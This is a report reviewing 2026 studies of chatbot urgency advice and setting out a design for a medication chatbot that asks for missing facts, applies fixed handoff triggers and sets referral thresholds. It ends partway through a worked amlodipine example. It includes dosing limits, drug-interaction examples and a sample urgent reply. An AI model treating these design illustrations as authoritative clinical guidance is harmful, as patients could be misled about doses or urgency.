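Few researchers have tested whether chatbots send the right people to a pharmacist. Many more have tested urgency advice, where a model is given a description of a patient and recommends staying at home, seeing a doctor or going to an emergency department. These tests are the closest large body of evidence, although most of their cases are about symptoms, not medicines. In the best-known test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the hospital group that ran the study, lists medication safety as a subject for future research.

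### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the product in January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They gave each of these 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played the problem down or up, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. That produced 960 responses. Each prompt asked for one of four letters:

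- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

Three physicians decided which letters were acceptable. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one, and the headline results come from that half:

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
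| A (home) | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B (weeks) | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C (24 to 48 hours) | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D (emergency) | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four vignettes. These were two versions each of two cases, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when someone with diabetes lacks insulin. A referee for the journal pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so the product hadn't really faced 960 separate tests.

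ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), it under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. The under-triage rate across all six emergencies was 17%.

In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign that breathing is failing. But they gave more weight to the patient still being able to speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

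The 65% over-triage rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from four scenarios: a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and fresh rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 34% of responses when the vignette included reassuring findings and in 95% when it didn't, but the study's correct answer was "monitor at home" in both cases. Advising someone with unexplained bleeding to see a doctor in the next few weeks is at most a mild error, and ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

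The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes at least two scenarios in which a medicine harms the patient. One patient has black stools after long use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Another feels sick and lightheaded after starting a thiazide, a blood pressure drug that can lower sodium to a dangerous level. The physicians accepted either C or D for both. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of its responses to vignettes of this kind, and nearly all its responses to them counted as correct. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT Health would send someone with black stools to hospital straight away.

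### How much the answer format matters

OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the model is continuously updated, according to Pulse, a British news site for family doctors. The study did use an unusual prompt, with instructions to rely only on the message and to pick a letter even if the model would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt mattered. They gave one of the 16 variants of each vignette to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. For two of the formats, they rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice without changing the facts. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the prose answers into letter answers.

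| Question | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Prose | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

The format barely affected overall accuracy, but it tripled the under-triage rate on the emergencies. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage was scored as a C, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A typical reply to the DKA case without blood results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two scoring models had instructions to judge the main recommendation and ignore the "if", so they scored this reply as a C.

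Whether such a reply is a miss depends on the patient. Someone with a glucose meter who follows the instructions will reach hospital quickly, but someone who stops reading at "get seen today" may wait for an appointment. About 60% of all the prose replies made urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient, who couldn't answer because the test allowed only one message.

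Models can be less likely to recommend emergency care when they must choose a lettered option than when they answer in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote an asthma case and collected 25 answers per model in each format. In prose, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When choosing a letter, the two Claude models still recommended it every time, but GPT-5.2 recommended it in only 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none.

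*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of this effect inside three small open models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate emergencies from other cases. The probe was almost perfect on activity from the case description, whether or not the prompt then asked for a letter. It did worse on activity from just before the model chose its letter. This suggests that the models register how urgent a case is but don't fully use that information when choosing.

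In the same experiments, answering in prose instead of multiple choice raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points but lowered the other two models' accuracy by 10 and 7 points, though the 7-point drop could easily be chance. Multiple choice therefore doesn't necessarily make models look worse than they are.

### What survives of the original finding

With the original prompts, the six other models missed 17% of emergencies, which contradicts the claim that chatbots in general miss half. All of those misses were on the asthma case without test results, and the physician who checked a sample of the replies doubted that the emergency department was the only right answer for that patient. This is one physician's opinion against that of three others, but most of the 52% miss rate depends on this case.

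The finding about ChatGPT Health itself is better supported. The replication compares the six models' 17% miss rate with 25% for ChatGPT Health, which missed one of the four emergency vignettes in the variants that the researchers reused. The 25% understates its miss rate because, for the asthma case without test results, the researchers happened to reuse the only one of 16 variants that it answered correctly. Its 33 misses in 64 responses across all the variants better indicate how it handled these vignettes in January 2026, when it ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini.

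ChatGPT Health's clearest error was on a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) that included blood results. It underestimated the urgency in 5 of 16 responses, while the six other models recommended the emergency department every time, in every format.

The replication didn't test the product's crisis banner, a message that links to a suicide helpline. The banner results bear directly on medicines because one scenario involved a patient who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message had no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal blood results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. Mount Sinai describes the alerts as inverted, appearing more reliably when the risk was lower. That pattern depends largely on one scenario, so "erratic" is a safer description, but erratic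 alerts are still a serious problem in a chatbot that people ask about overdoses.

### Urgency in conversation

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' multiple-choice answers with their conversational replies on many more cases. It combined five collections, including Reddit posts and the ChatGPT Health vignettes, into 914 cases, 527 of which had a single agreed answer. Twelve models answered each case both by choosing a letter and by replying as they would in a normal chat. GPT-4.1 then judged how urgent the chat reply made the situation sound.

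All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. The table gives four of them and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Over-triage, letter | Over-triage, chat | Under-triage, letter | Under-triage, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 7% | 3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 3% | 15% | 36% |
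| Average of twelve | 18% | 5% | 12% | 24% |

In emergencies, the chat replies often began with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to an emergency department further down. Conditional replies like these also produced the 50% in the replication, so part of the increase again depends on how a judge scores them. However, GPT-4.1 agreed with two human raters on 75% and 84% of a sample, and the raters agreed with each other on 73%, so it wasn't an unusually harsh judge.

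Half of the 527 cases were emergencies, a far higher share than a chatbot would get in everyday use. Chat replies were more accurate than letters on the less urgent cases and less accurate on the more urgent ones. A chatbot that handles mostly minor problems could therefore make fewer errors overall with chat replies than with letters, but miss more emergencies.

Doctors often disagree about urgency too. Five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases, and Linzmayer and colleagues excluded about a third of the cases from their accuracy test because the physicians disagreed too much. Scores on the remaining cases probably overstate how well models would do on everything people ask.

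An under-triage rate also doesn't measure how large the errors are. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which uses 10,030 emergency department cases and a five-level scale, one system under-triaged 67% of the most urgent patients, nearly always by only one level. A person at home would need emergency care at either level. Another system put 45% of the same patients at least two levels too low, which is much more worrying.

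### What a short prompt changes

If chat replies are too soft, a developer could tell the model to give clear advice. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested this in *CARE-Bench* with eleven models on 269 stages of patient conversations. At each stage, the right action was either to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They gave the models only the patient's words at first, then the same words with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

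The instruction improved ten of the eleven models on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives each of the four actions equal weight. But even the best prompted model scored only 63, and the instruction mostly exchanged one kind of error for another:

| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
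| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 6% | 43% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 5% | 34% | 48% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 8% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 18% | 62% | 35% |

"Missed care" means not recommending a professional to someone who needed one. "Unnecessary care" means recommending one to someone who could manage at home or who should have been asked more questions first. With the instruction, missed care fell in ten of the eleven models and unnecessary care rose in nine. In Claude Haiku 4.5, missed care rose and unnecessary care fell, so a developer can't assume that a cautious-sounding prompt will make a model more cautious.

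The models did worst when they needed to ask the user for more information. They asked only 19% of the time without the instruction and 34% with it. More often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment. In one example, the user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told them to lie down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked about their symptoms. Someone who feels dizzy because of new blood pressure tablets might stop reading before they get to the questions.

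These figures call for some caution because GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and classified the replies, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee. Hua and colleagues limited replies to 300 tokens (roughly 225 words), which may have cut short 14% of the replies without the instruction and 4% of those with it, so the instruction's benefit may be slightly overstated.

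### Patients' own messages

Questions that people send to doctors online are closer to what a medication chatbot receives. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six models on 300 messages from a consultation website where patients ask about medicines as well as symptoms. The models sorted the messages into self-care, a scheduled visit, urgent review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. They did this with zero, four and twelve examples in the prompt.

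Claude Haiku 4.5 with twelve examples did best, with a macro-F1 of 48 out of 100. The six-model average rose from 35 with no examples to 36 with four and 41 with twelve, though some models did worse with four than with none.

GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 40, but put 98% of the urgent and emergency messages in one of the top two categories. A service that most wants to avoid missed referrals might prefer it, if its clinicians could handle the extra messages.

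Urgent review was the hardest category. Even when two models agreed that a message belonged there, they were right only about a quarter of the time. This is partly because of the labels, which two researchers set by correcting another model's answers, without a clinician. The models are also small or dated. But these messages often leave out how severe a problem is or whether it is getting worse, which makes the category hard for newer models too.

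Newer chatbots do better when specialists grade their written replies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about lung problems and their treatment (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These are probably the best figures in this section for ordinary replies from recent chatbots, but they cover only one branch of medicine.

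Tests that supply all the necessary details may overstate how well models judge urgency. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (Lin) describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults received medical scenarios and used either a chatbot or their usual source of information. When researchers typed in the full scenarios, the chatbots recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios themselves, this fell to 44%, no better than for people using a search engine. Participants often left out facts that the chatbot needed.

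### Which findings apply to medicines

Models will probably also soften urgent advice in conversations about medication, because all twelve models did this across very different kinds of cases. For the person who took too much Tylenol for a toothache, a softened reply would suggest calling a doctor if the nausea continues and mention a poison centre only in its last paragraph. Developers should therefore test whole replies rather than multiple-choice letters, and check that the most urgent action comes first.

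In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health gave too much weight to how well the patient seemed at the time. That mistake may be even more dangerous with medicines, because someone who has taken an acetaminophen overdose may seem nearly well. But an overdose question often includes the amount taken, which a program like webPOISONCONTROL can compare with a limit, while most chest pains and headaches can't be assessed with such a simple check.

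Models probably also struggle to use facts that come up late in a conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in conversations between nurses and patients, and found that nothing the patient said after describing the main complaint improved the models' judgements. This may depend on the task, since the models in CARE-Bench were usually more accurate once they had all the information. Late facts matter for medication questions because people tend to start with the symptom and mention their tablets later, if at all. Developers also can't count on a model to signal its doubts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models stated high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed, although GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe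 errors in *ELICITED* (2026).

The difficulty models have with intermediate levels of urgency probably extends to medication questions too. Many of these questions call for advice such as "Phone the pharmacy today", which falls between routine and emergency.

The error rates shouldn't carry over to a medication chatbot, because the tests contain far more emergencies than it would see and their scales measure how soon someone needs care, not who should provide it. Someone who has taken their evening tablets twice may need to call a poison centre within minutes and then stay at home. On the four-letter scale, a rating of A would leave out the call, and with a D they would go to hospital before anyone had checked the dose. Over-triage is also less of a burden when it leads to a phone call to a pharmacist rather than a doctor's appointment.

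## Recognising that a question needs more facts or a human

A chatbot can have good reason not to answer a medication question straight away, but what it should do instead depends on the reason.

| Obstacle | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the user can supply is missing | Can I take more paracetamol? | Ask for it |
| The model is unsure of its knowledge | Can I open my capsules and mix them with yoghurt? | Look it up, and refer if that doesn't settle it |
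| The case needs a human however sure the model is | I'm pregnant and take valproate for epilepsy. Should I stop? | Refer |

A model may have accurate information on the risks of valproate in pregnancy, but it can't change the prescription, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. It also can't work out from general facts about paracetamol when the user took their last dose. A rule such as "refer when confidence is low" would handle both questions badly, because it might send the paracetamol question to a pharmacist, who would only ask about the last dose, and let the model answer the valproate question without a pharmacist.

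### How often models ask

Models seldom ask for missing facts unless something in the message sounds dangerous. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with physician-written marking criteria. In 181 of the conversations, physicians thought the model needed more context but saw no obvious danger. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of these without asking anything, the lowest rate of the five, and DeepSeek R1 answered 96%, the highest. On another 180 conversations that lacked context but might be urgent, the failure rate was only 5% to 36%.

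Handler and colleagues conclude that models detect signs of danger more readily than missing information. That is probably right, but the two rates measure different things. A model failed a low-risk question if it didn't ask for clarification and an urgent one if it didn't escalate. A model could therefore have passed every urgent question by sending the patient to hospital without asking any questions.

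The researchers also tried a safety prompt that told the models to recommend immediate care for emergencies and to express uncertainty when they lacked information. It didn't tell them to ask questions. The prompt cut the failure rate by 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 test conversations. In one conversation, a patient described recurring hand tremors. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 listed fewer causes and put seeing a healthcare provider first, which raised its score from 0.08 to 0.75. A medication chatbot should first ask what the patient takes, because tremor can be a side effect of an asthma inhaler or a sign of too much lithium.

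Kousar and colleagues found that language models were, on average, least accurate on DoseBench questions with missing dosing information. Their average accuracy in this category was 43.4%, though individual models ranged from 19.4% to 77.8%.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

Many tests let a model either answer or abstain, so they can't show whether it would have asked a question or called for a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models decide on a diagnosis, ask for another fact, or defer to a clinician. They built 200 test cases from 50 synthetic patients in a diagnosis dataset, with four versions of each patient that revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the recorded evidence. The models weren't told how much was hidden. A model that asked could pick one hidden fact from a list, and then had to decide or defer.

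| Model | Decided at once | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two models chose different actions. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred 17 times as often as Gemini on identical evidence, so a company that switched models could greatly change its referral rate without meaning to.

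Qwen generated requests for more information in half of the cases where it already had the complete record. This may not be a mistake, since a complete synthetic record can still contain too little for a confident diagnosis. But a chatbot that did this would need a limit on its questions.

The extra facts made Qwen more willing to decide, but it is less clear that they made it more accurate. Yang and Wu compared the fact that Qwen chose with one picked at random, in the 105 cases where it asked and something was left to reveal:

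| After one more fact | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 71 (67.6%) | 60 (57.1%) |
| Decided correctly | 46 (43.8%) | 40 (38.1%) |
| Decided wrongly | 25 (23.8%) | 20 (19.0%) |

When Qwen chose its own question, it made six more correct diagnoses and five more wrong ones. The increases in decisions and in correct diagnoses could both be due to chance. After a user replies to a chatbot's question, the chatbot has to check whether it now has enough information before it answers.

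Adding the option to ask didn't make Qwen safer overall either. When it could only decide or abstain, it was right in 52.5% of the 200 cases and wrong in 16%. When it could also ask, it was right in 39% and wrong in 15%.

The dataset records each patient's diagnosis but not whether the model should have decided, asked or deferred, which seriously limits how useful these results are for designing referrals. The study can show that GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more than Gemini, but not which of them deferred correctly. The prompt also told the models that they were not providing patient care, which may have affected how often they deferred. A version for medicines would need pharmacists to label the right action for each question.

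### Choosing a follow-up question

A follow-up question is worth asking if the possible replies would lead to different advice. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The system interprets the message, uses a map of medical facts to list the plausible explanations, and asks for the missing facts about the patient that would distinguish between them. The researchers tested it on 1,034 symptom queries and 487 questions about whether a food was safe for someone. The added facts made the models' answers less uncertain, though the Qwen results show that a more certain answer isn't always more accurate.

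When someone asks "Can I take more paracetamol?", the times and amounts of their recent doses pass this test. The location of the pain doesn't, although it could matter for other reasons.

Models acting as triage nurses tend to miss a lot of information about medicines. *ELICITED* had 11 models interview the same simulated emergency patients, whose answers came from real hospital records. The models had uncovered only 7% to 10% of the available facts about medical history and home medicines after two questions, and 43% to 57% after ten. Some of those facts wouldn't have affected the urgency of the case, so missing them wasn't always a failure. But an incomplete medication list could easily lead to a wrong answer about drug interactions.

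The models performed almost equally well after six questions and then diverged. Those that did best by the tenth tended to mix specific questions with open ones, such as "Is there anything else you take?" An open question can reveal a herbal remedy or a borrowed tablet that the model had no reason to ask about.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots, gives lower scores to assistants that regularly ask several questions at once. A chatbot that asks one question per message should start with the most urgent, in case the user stops replying. If the user doesn't know the answer, as often happens with kidney function, the chatbot should refer them to a pharmacist instead of asking again.

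### Measuring how sure a model is

Even when no fact is missing, the chatbot has to judge whether the model's answer is reliable. Developers can use four main signals for this.

**Stated confidence** is the easiest signal to get, because the developer only has to ask the model how sure it is. But this confidence is often wrong, as the DoseBench results showed.

**Answer probabilities** come from the model, which calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. If the answer must be "yes", "no" or "can't say", the developer can compare their probabilities. Comparing answers in ordinary prose is harder because "yes" and "that's fine" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. Some companies also don't reveal the probabilities for their reasoning models.

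**Agreement across repeated samples** measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a test on medical images, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 80% of one set of questions correctly but had an agreement score of 100%. The score was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

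**Conformal prediction** uses questions with known answers to decide how many possible answers the model should keep open. Suppose that a developer has nine such dosing questions, and that the model gave the correct answers these probabilities:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30

The lowest is 0.30, so for each new question the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

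| New question | Yes | No | Can't say | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | Yes and no |

The chatbot can answer Question A because only one answer is left. Question B still has two answers that contradict each other, so the chatbot needs more facts or a pharmacist's help before it can answer.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to be the one whose correct answer has the lowest probability, so this method keeps the new question's correct answer at least 90% of the time. Nine questions are too few for a real system, because one unusual question could change the threshold a lot. With 99 questions, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest probability among the correct answers.

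The 90% is an average over all questions, so the system could keep the right answer for nearly every question about storage and miss it for many questions about pregnancy. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the answer is right 90% of the time when only one is left, because questions with several answers left count towards the average too. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty signals depends on the medical specialty and the type of question, so a developer should check each type of medication question separately.

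### Do these signals detect the right problem?

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied conformal prediction to about 2,000 medical exam questions. For most models, accuracy was lower when more answers were kept open, so the number of open answers gives some indication of how reliable a model's answer is. The researchers then made the questions harder by removing the most informative fact from each one and adding an option to abstain.

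Removing the fact changed the number of answers kept much less than adding the option did. This may be partly because a longer list has more options to keep. Even so, it suggests that a model's probabilities can stay much the same when an essential fact is removed, so a chatbot needs a separate check for missing facts.

The models also rarely used the option to abstain when it was appropriate. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and thought an expert would abstain on 38. Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. The sample is small, and the study's models date from 2024 and 2025.

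Newer models have the same problem on multiple-choice tests. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models seldom abstained even when they could not see the question. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from exam questions, and the five models they tested still chose one of the remaining options about 70% of the time. A safety prompt reduced this to 48%.

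As with urgency advice, however, exam results poorly predict how a model behaves in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of those five models at abstaining on exam questions but the second worst on the HealthBench conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst on the exams but close to the best in conversation. Training can also change how often a model abstains.

A model's confidence would be most useful if it fell when the model was about to make a dangerous mistake. *ELICITED* tested this by giving each model a finished triage conversation and asking for the probability of each of five urgency levels. A severe error meant placing a patient who belonged in one of the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were at least as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident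 in theirs.

This is encouraging for the strongest models, but developers can't yet use it to flag likely errors. An average drop in confidence doesn't show how many errors a confidence cutoff would catch or how many correct answers it would flag. The triage levels treated as correct also came from the hospital's own records, which contain mistakes.

### Fixed triggers for a human

Some questions need a human even if the model's answer is correct. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* scored 300 replies from six small models for risky wording, such as telling a patient to stop a medicine, and for factual problems. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation −0.07). This suggests that a test of factual quality won't find all the replies that could cause harm. It doesn't prove that false statements are unrelated to risk, because the factual score mostly measured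 whether a reply left out essential points.

For these cases, a developer can write fixed triggers that ignore the model's confidence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Where to send the user |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | More than the safe limit, or any deliberate overdose | Poison centre; emergency service if it was deliberate or the person is seriously unwell |
| Pregnancy | Starting, stopping or continuing a medicine | Pharmacist or prescriber |
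| Young child | A dose for a baby, or a medicine with no labelled dose for the child's age | Pharmacist |
| Kidney failure | Dialysis, severe kidney disease or passing very little urine | Pharmacist or prescriber; urgent medical care for new symptoms |
| Narrow-margin drug | Changing a dose, missing several doses or adding a medicine | Pharmacist or prescriber |
| Severe reaction | Swelling of the face or throat, trouble breathing or a blistering rash | Emergency service |

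In a narrow-margin drug, such as warfarin, lithium or digoxin, the dose that works is close to the dose that harms. Published lists of high-alert medicines are a good starting point for identifying these and other risky drugs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, compiled its community list from error reports, published research and expert advice (ISMP, 2021). The *High-Alert Medication List* (2026) from Health PEI, a Canadian provincial health service, names five oral blood thinners, including warfarin and apixaban. Health PEI also tells staff to treat new drugs in a listed class as high-alert until the next update. A chatbot should do the same by matching drug classes as well as names.

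Whether the model hands off to a pharmacist should depend on both the drug and what the user wants to do with it. *High-Alert Medication List Is Effective When Combined With Risk-Reduction Strategies* (Pharmacy Times, 2022) explains that mistakes with high-alert drugs do more harm but aren't necessarily more common. Not every question about these drugs needs a pharmacist. For example, someone who asks whether to take apixaban with food needs one sentence from the leaflet.

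Questions about children need their own handoff trigger, partly because many children's doses depend on weight. ECRI's *ISMP releases 2025-2026 targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* includes getting a patient's weight to check such doses. Overdose limits that depend on weight may also have a cap. A staff guide from webPOISONCONTROL (2022) gives two limits for the decongestant pseudoephedrine, 16 mg per kilogram of body weight and 240 mg in total. For a 20 kg child, the weight limit would be 320 mg, so the 240 mg cap applies. In the guide's example, a child has swallowed a product containing pseudoephedrine and a cough suppressant, and the guide advises calling because of the cough suppressant. A program therefore has to check every ingredient.

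Fixed triggers can also mark where an automated tool stops being reliable. Besides the exclusions described earlier, such as pregnancy, webPOISONCONTROL's *Facts* says users should call a poison centre instead if the person is younger than six months or older than 79. Many of these people may be in no danger, but the tool's rules weren't written for them. The National Capital Poison Center's *Our research* reports that, among 9,256 people who used the tool, it told 73.3% to stay at home, 24.5% to call and 2.1% to go to an emergency department. The study recorded no deaths or major harm, but automated follow-up reached only 31.2% of those who stayed at home.

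### What fixed triggers miss

Triggers work only on what the user reveals. A woman who doesn't know she is pregnant won't mention it, and someone may write "my heart tablet" instead of "digoxin". A language model can recognise more phrases like this than a keyword list can, but it can also misread them.

Triggers also miss dangerous combinations of ordinary drugs, such as naproxen and sertraline, so an interaction checker has to cover such pairs.

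Other triggers refer too many people. A keyword search for "pregnant" would refer someone who wrote "I'm not pregnant", and one for "warfarin" would refer someone who no longer takes it. Even a correct match can lead to an unnecessary referral, as with someone on warfarin who only needs to be told not to take ibuprofen. A sensible exception would let the chatbot advise against an optional medicine that the user hasn't taken yet, but require a pharmacist to approve taking it.

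Asking a model to judge the context could reduce these errors, but not reliably. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, three models used the same written rules to decide whether replies mentioned a high-alert drug in a risky context. Their agreement was at most 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the most serious triggers, accepting some unnecessary referrals is safer.

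### Putting the checks in order

A chatbot could combine these checks as follows:

1. **Look for an emergency or overdose.** If there is one, refer the user immediately and leave other questions for later.
2. **Ask for a missing fact** if it would change the advice. Return to step 1 after every reply, and stop asking if the user doesn't know.
3. **Check the other fixed triggers** against both the drug and what the user wants to do.
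4. **Look up the answer** in the label, an interaction checker or a dose calculator.
5. **Check how sure the model is.** If the answer is still doubtful, refer the user. How much doubt is too much depends on the harm that each kind of error would cause.
6. **Answer**, and mention anything that would change the advice.

The confidence check comes late in the sequence because a low score may only mean that a fact is missing, and a high score can't override a handoff trigger. This order is a reasonable design based on the studies' separate findings, but none of them tested the whole sequence.

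Suppose a 74-year-old man writes, "Can I take ibuprofen with my water tablet?" Nothing in the message suggests an emergency. The most useful first question is whether he has already taken any, because the model needs to know whether the ibuprofen may already have harmed him or is only a future risk.

If he says no, the chatbot asks what else he takes. He replies that he takes furosemide (the water tablet) and ramipril for his blood pressure. Adding ibuprofen to these two can damage the kidneys, especially at his age. An interaction checker can confirm the risk, so he doesn't need a pharmacist for this. The chatbot tells him not to take ibuprofen, checks that he has no liver disease and isn't already taking paracetamol, and then suggests paracetamol instead.

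If he says that he has taken ibuprofen three times a day since Saturday, the chatbot returns to step 1 and asks whether he feels unwell or is passing less urine than usual. He replies that he has hardly passed any since yesterday. The chatbot should now refer him without waiting for the names of his other medicines:

> Stop taking ibuprofen. Passing very little urine can mean that your kidneys aren't working properly, and ibuprofen with a water tablet can cause this. You need to be seen and have a blood test today. Call your doctor now, or go to an emergency department if you can't be seen today. Take all your medicines with you, and ask before you take the next water tablet. If you become confused or short of breath, call an ambulance.

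The model's confidence that ibuprofen was a bad idea could be the same in both conversations, so it wouldn't show which man needed a blood test. A list of high-alert drugs probably wouldn't either, because ibuprofen, furosemide and ramipril are all everyday medicines.

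## Choosing the risk level at which to hand off

Even after a chatbot has asked good questions and checked every fixed trigger, there may still be, say, a 5% chance that the user needs a human. Whether that is enough to refer them depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. An unneeded call to a poison centre takes a few minutes, but missing a dangerous overdose could kill someone.

### From two costs to a threshold

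Let p be the probability that the user needs a human. An unnecessary referral has a cost, C_over, and a missed referral has a cost, C_under. A correct decision costs nothing. Averaged over many similar users:

- answering costs p × C_under, because it is a mistake only for users who needed a human
- referring costs (1 − p) × C_over, because it is a mistake only for users who didn't

Referring is better when (1 − p) × C_over is less than p × C_under. Rearranging this gives the **referral threshold**:

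refer when p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

The risk threshold for handing off depends only on how many times worse a missed referral is than an unnecessary one. If a missed referral is r times worse, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + r).

| Cost ratio | Referral threshold | Unnecessary referrals for each necessary one, among users right at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
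| 20 | 4.8% | 20 |

A sensible threshold produces many referrals that turn out to be unnecessary. The National Capital Poison Center's *Double dosing* describes a 19-year-old who accidentally took a double dose (600 mg) of long-acting bupropion, an antidepressant. That amount can cause seizures, so a poison centre sent her to hospital, where she spent many hours without symptoms. Sending her was still the right decision if her risk beforehand was above the threshold.

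### A blood pressure tablet taken twice

Someone writes, "I took my amlodipine twice this morning by mistake. I feel fine. Do I need to do anything?" Amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, relaxes the blood vessels, and too much can lower blood pressure dangerously.

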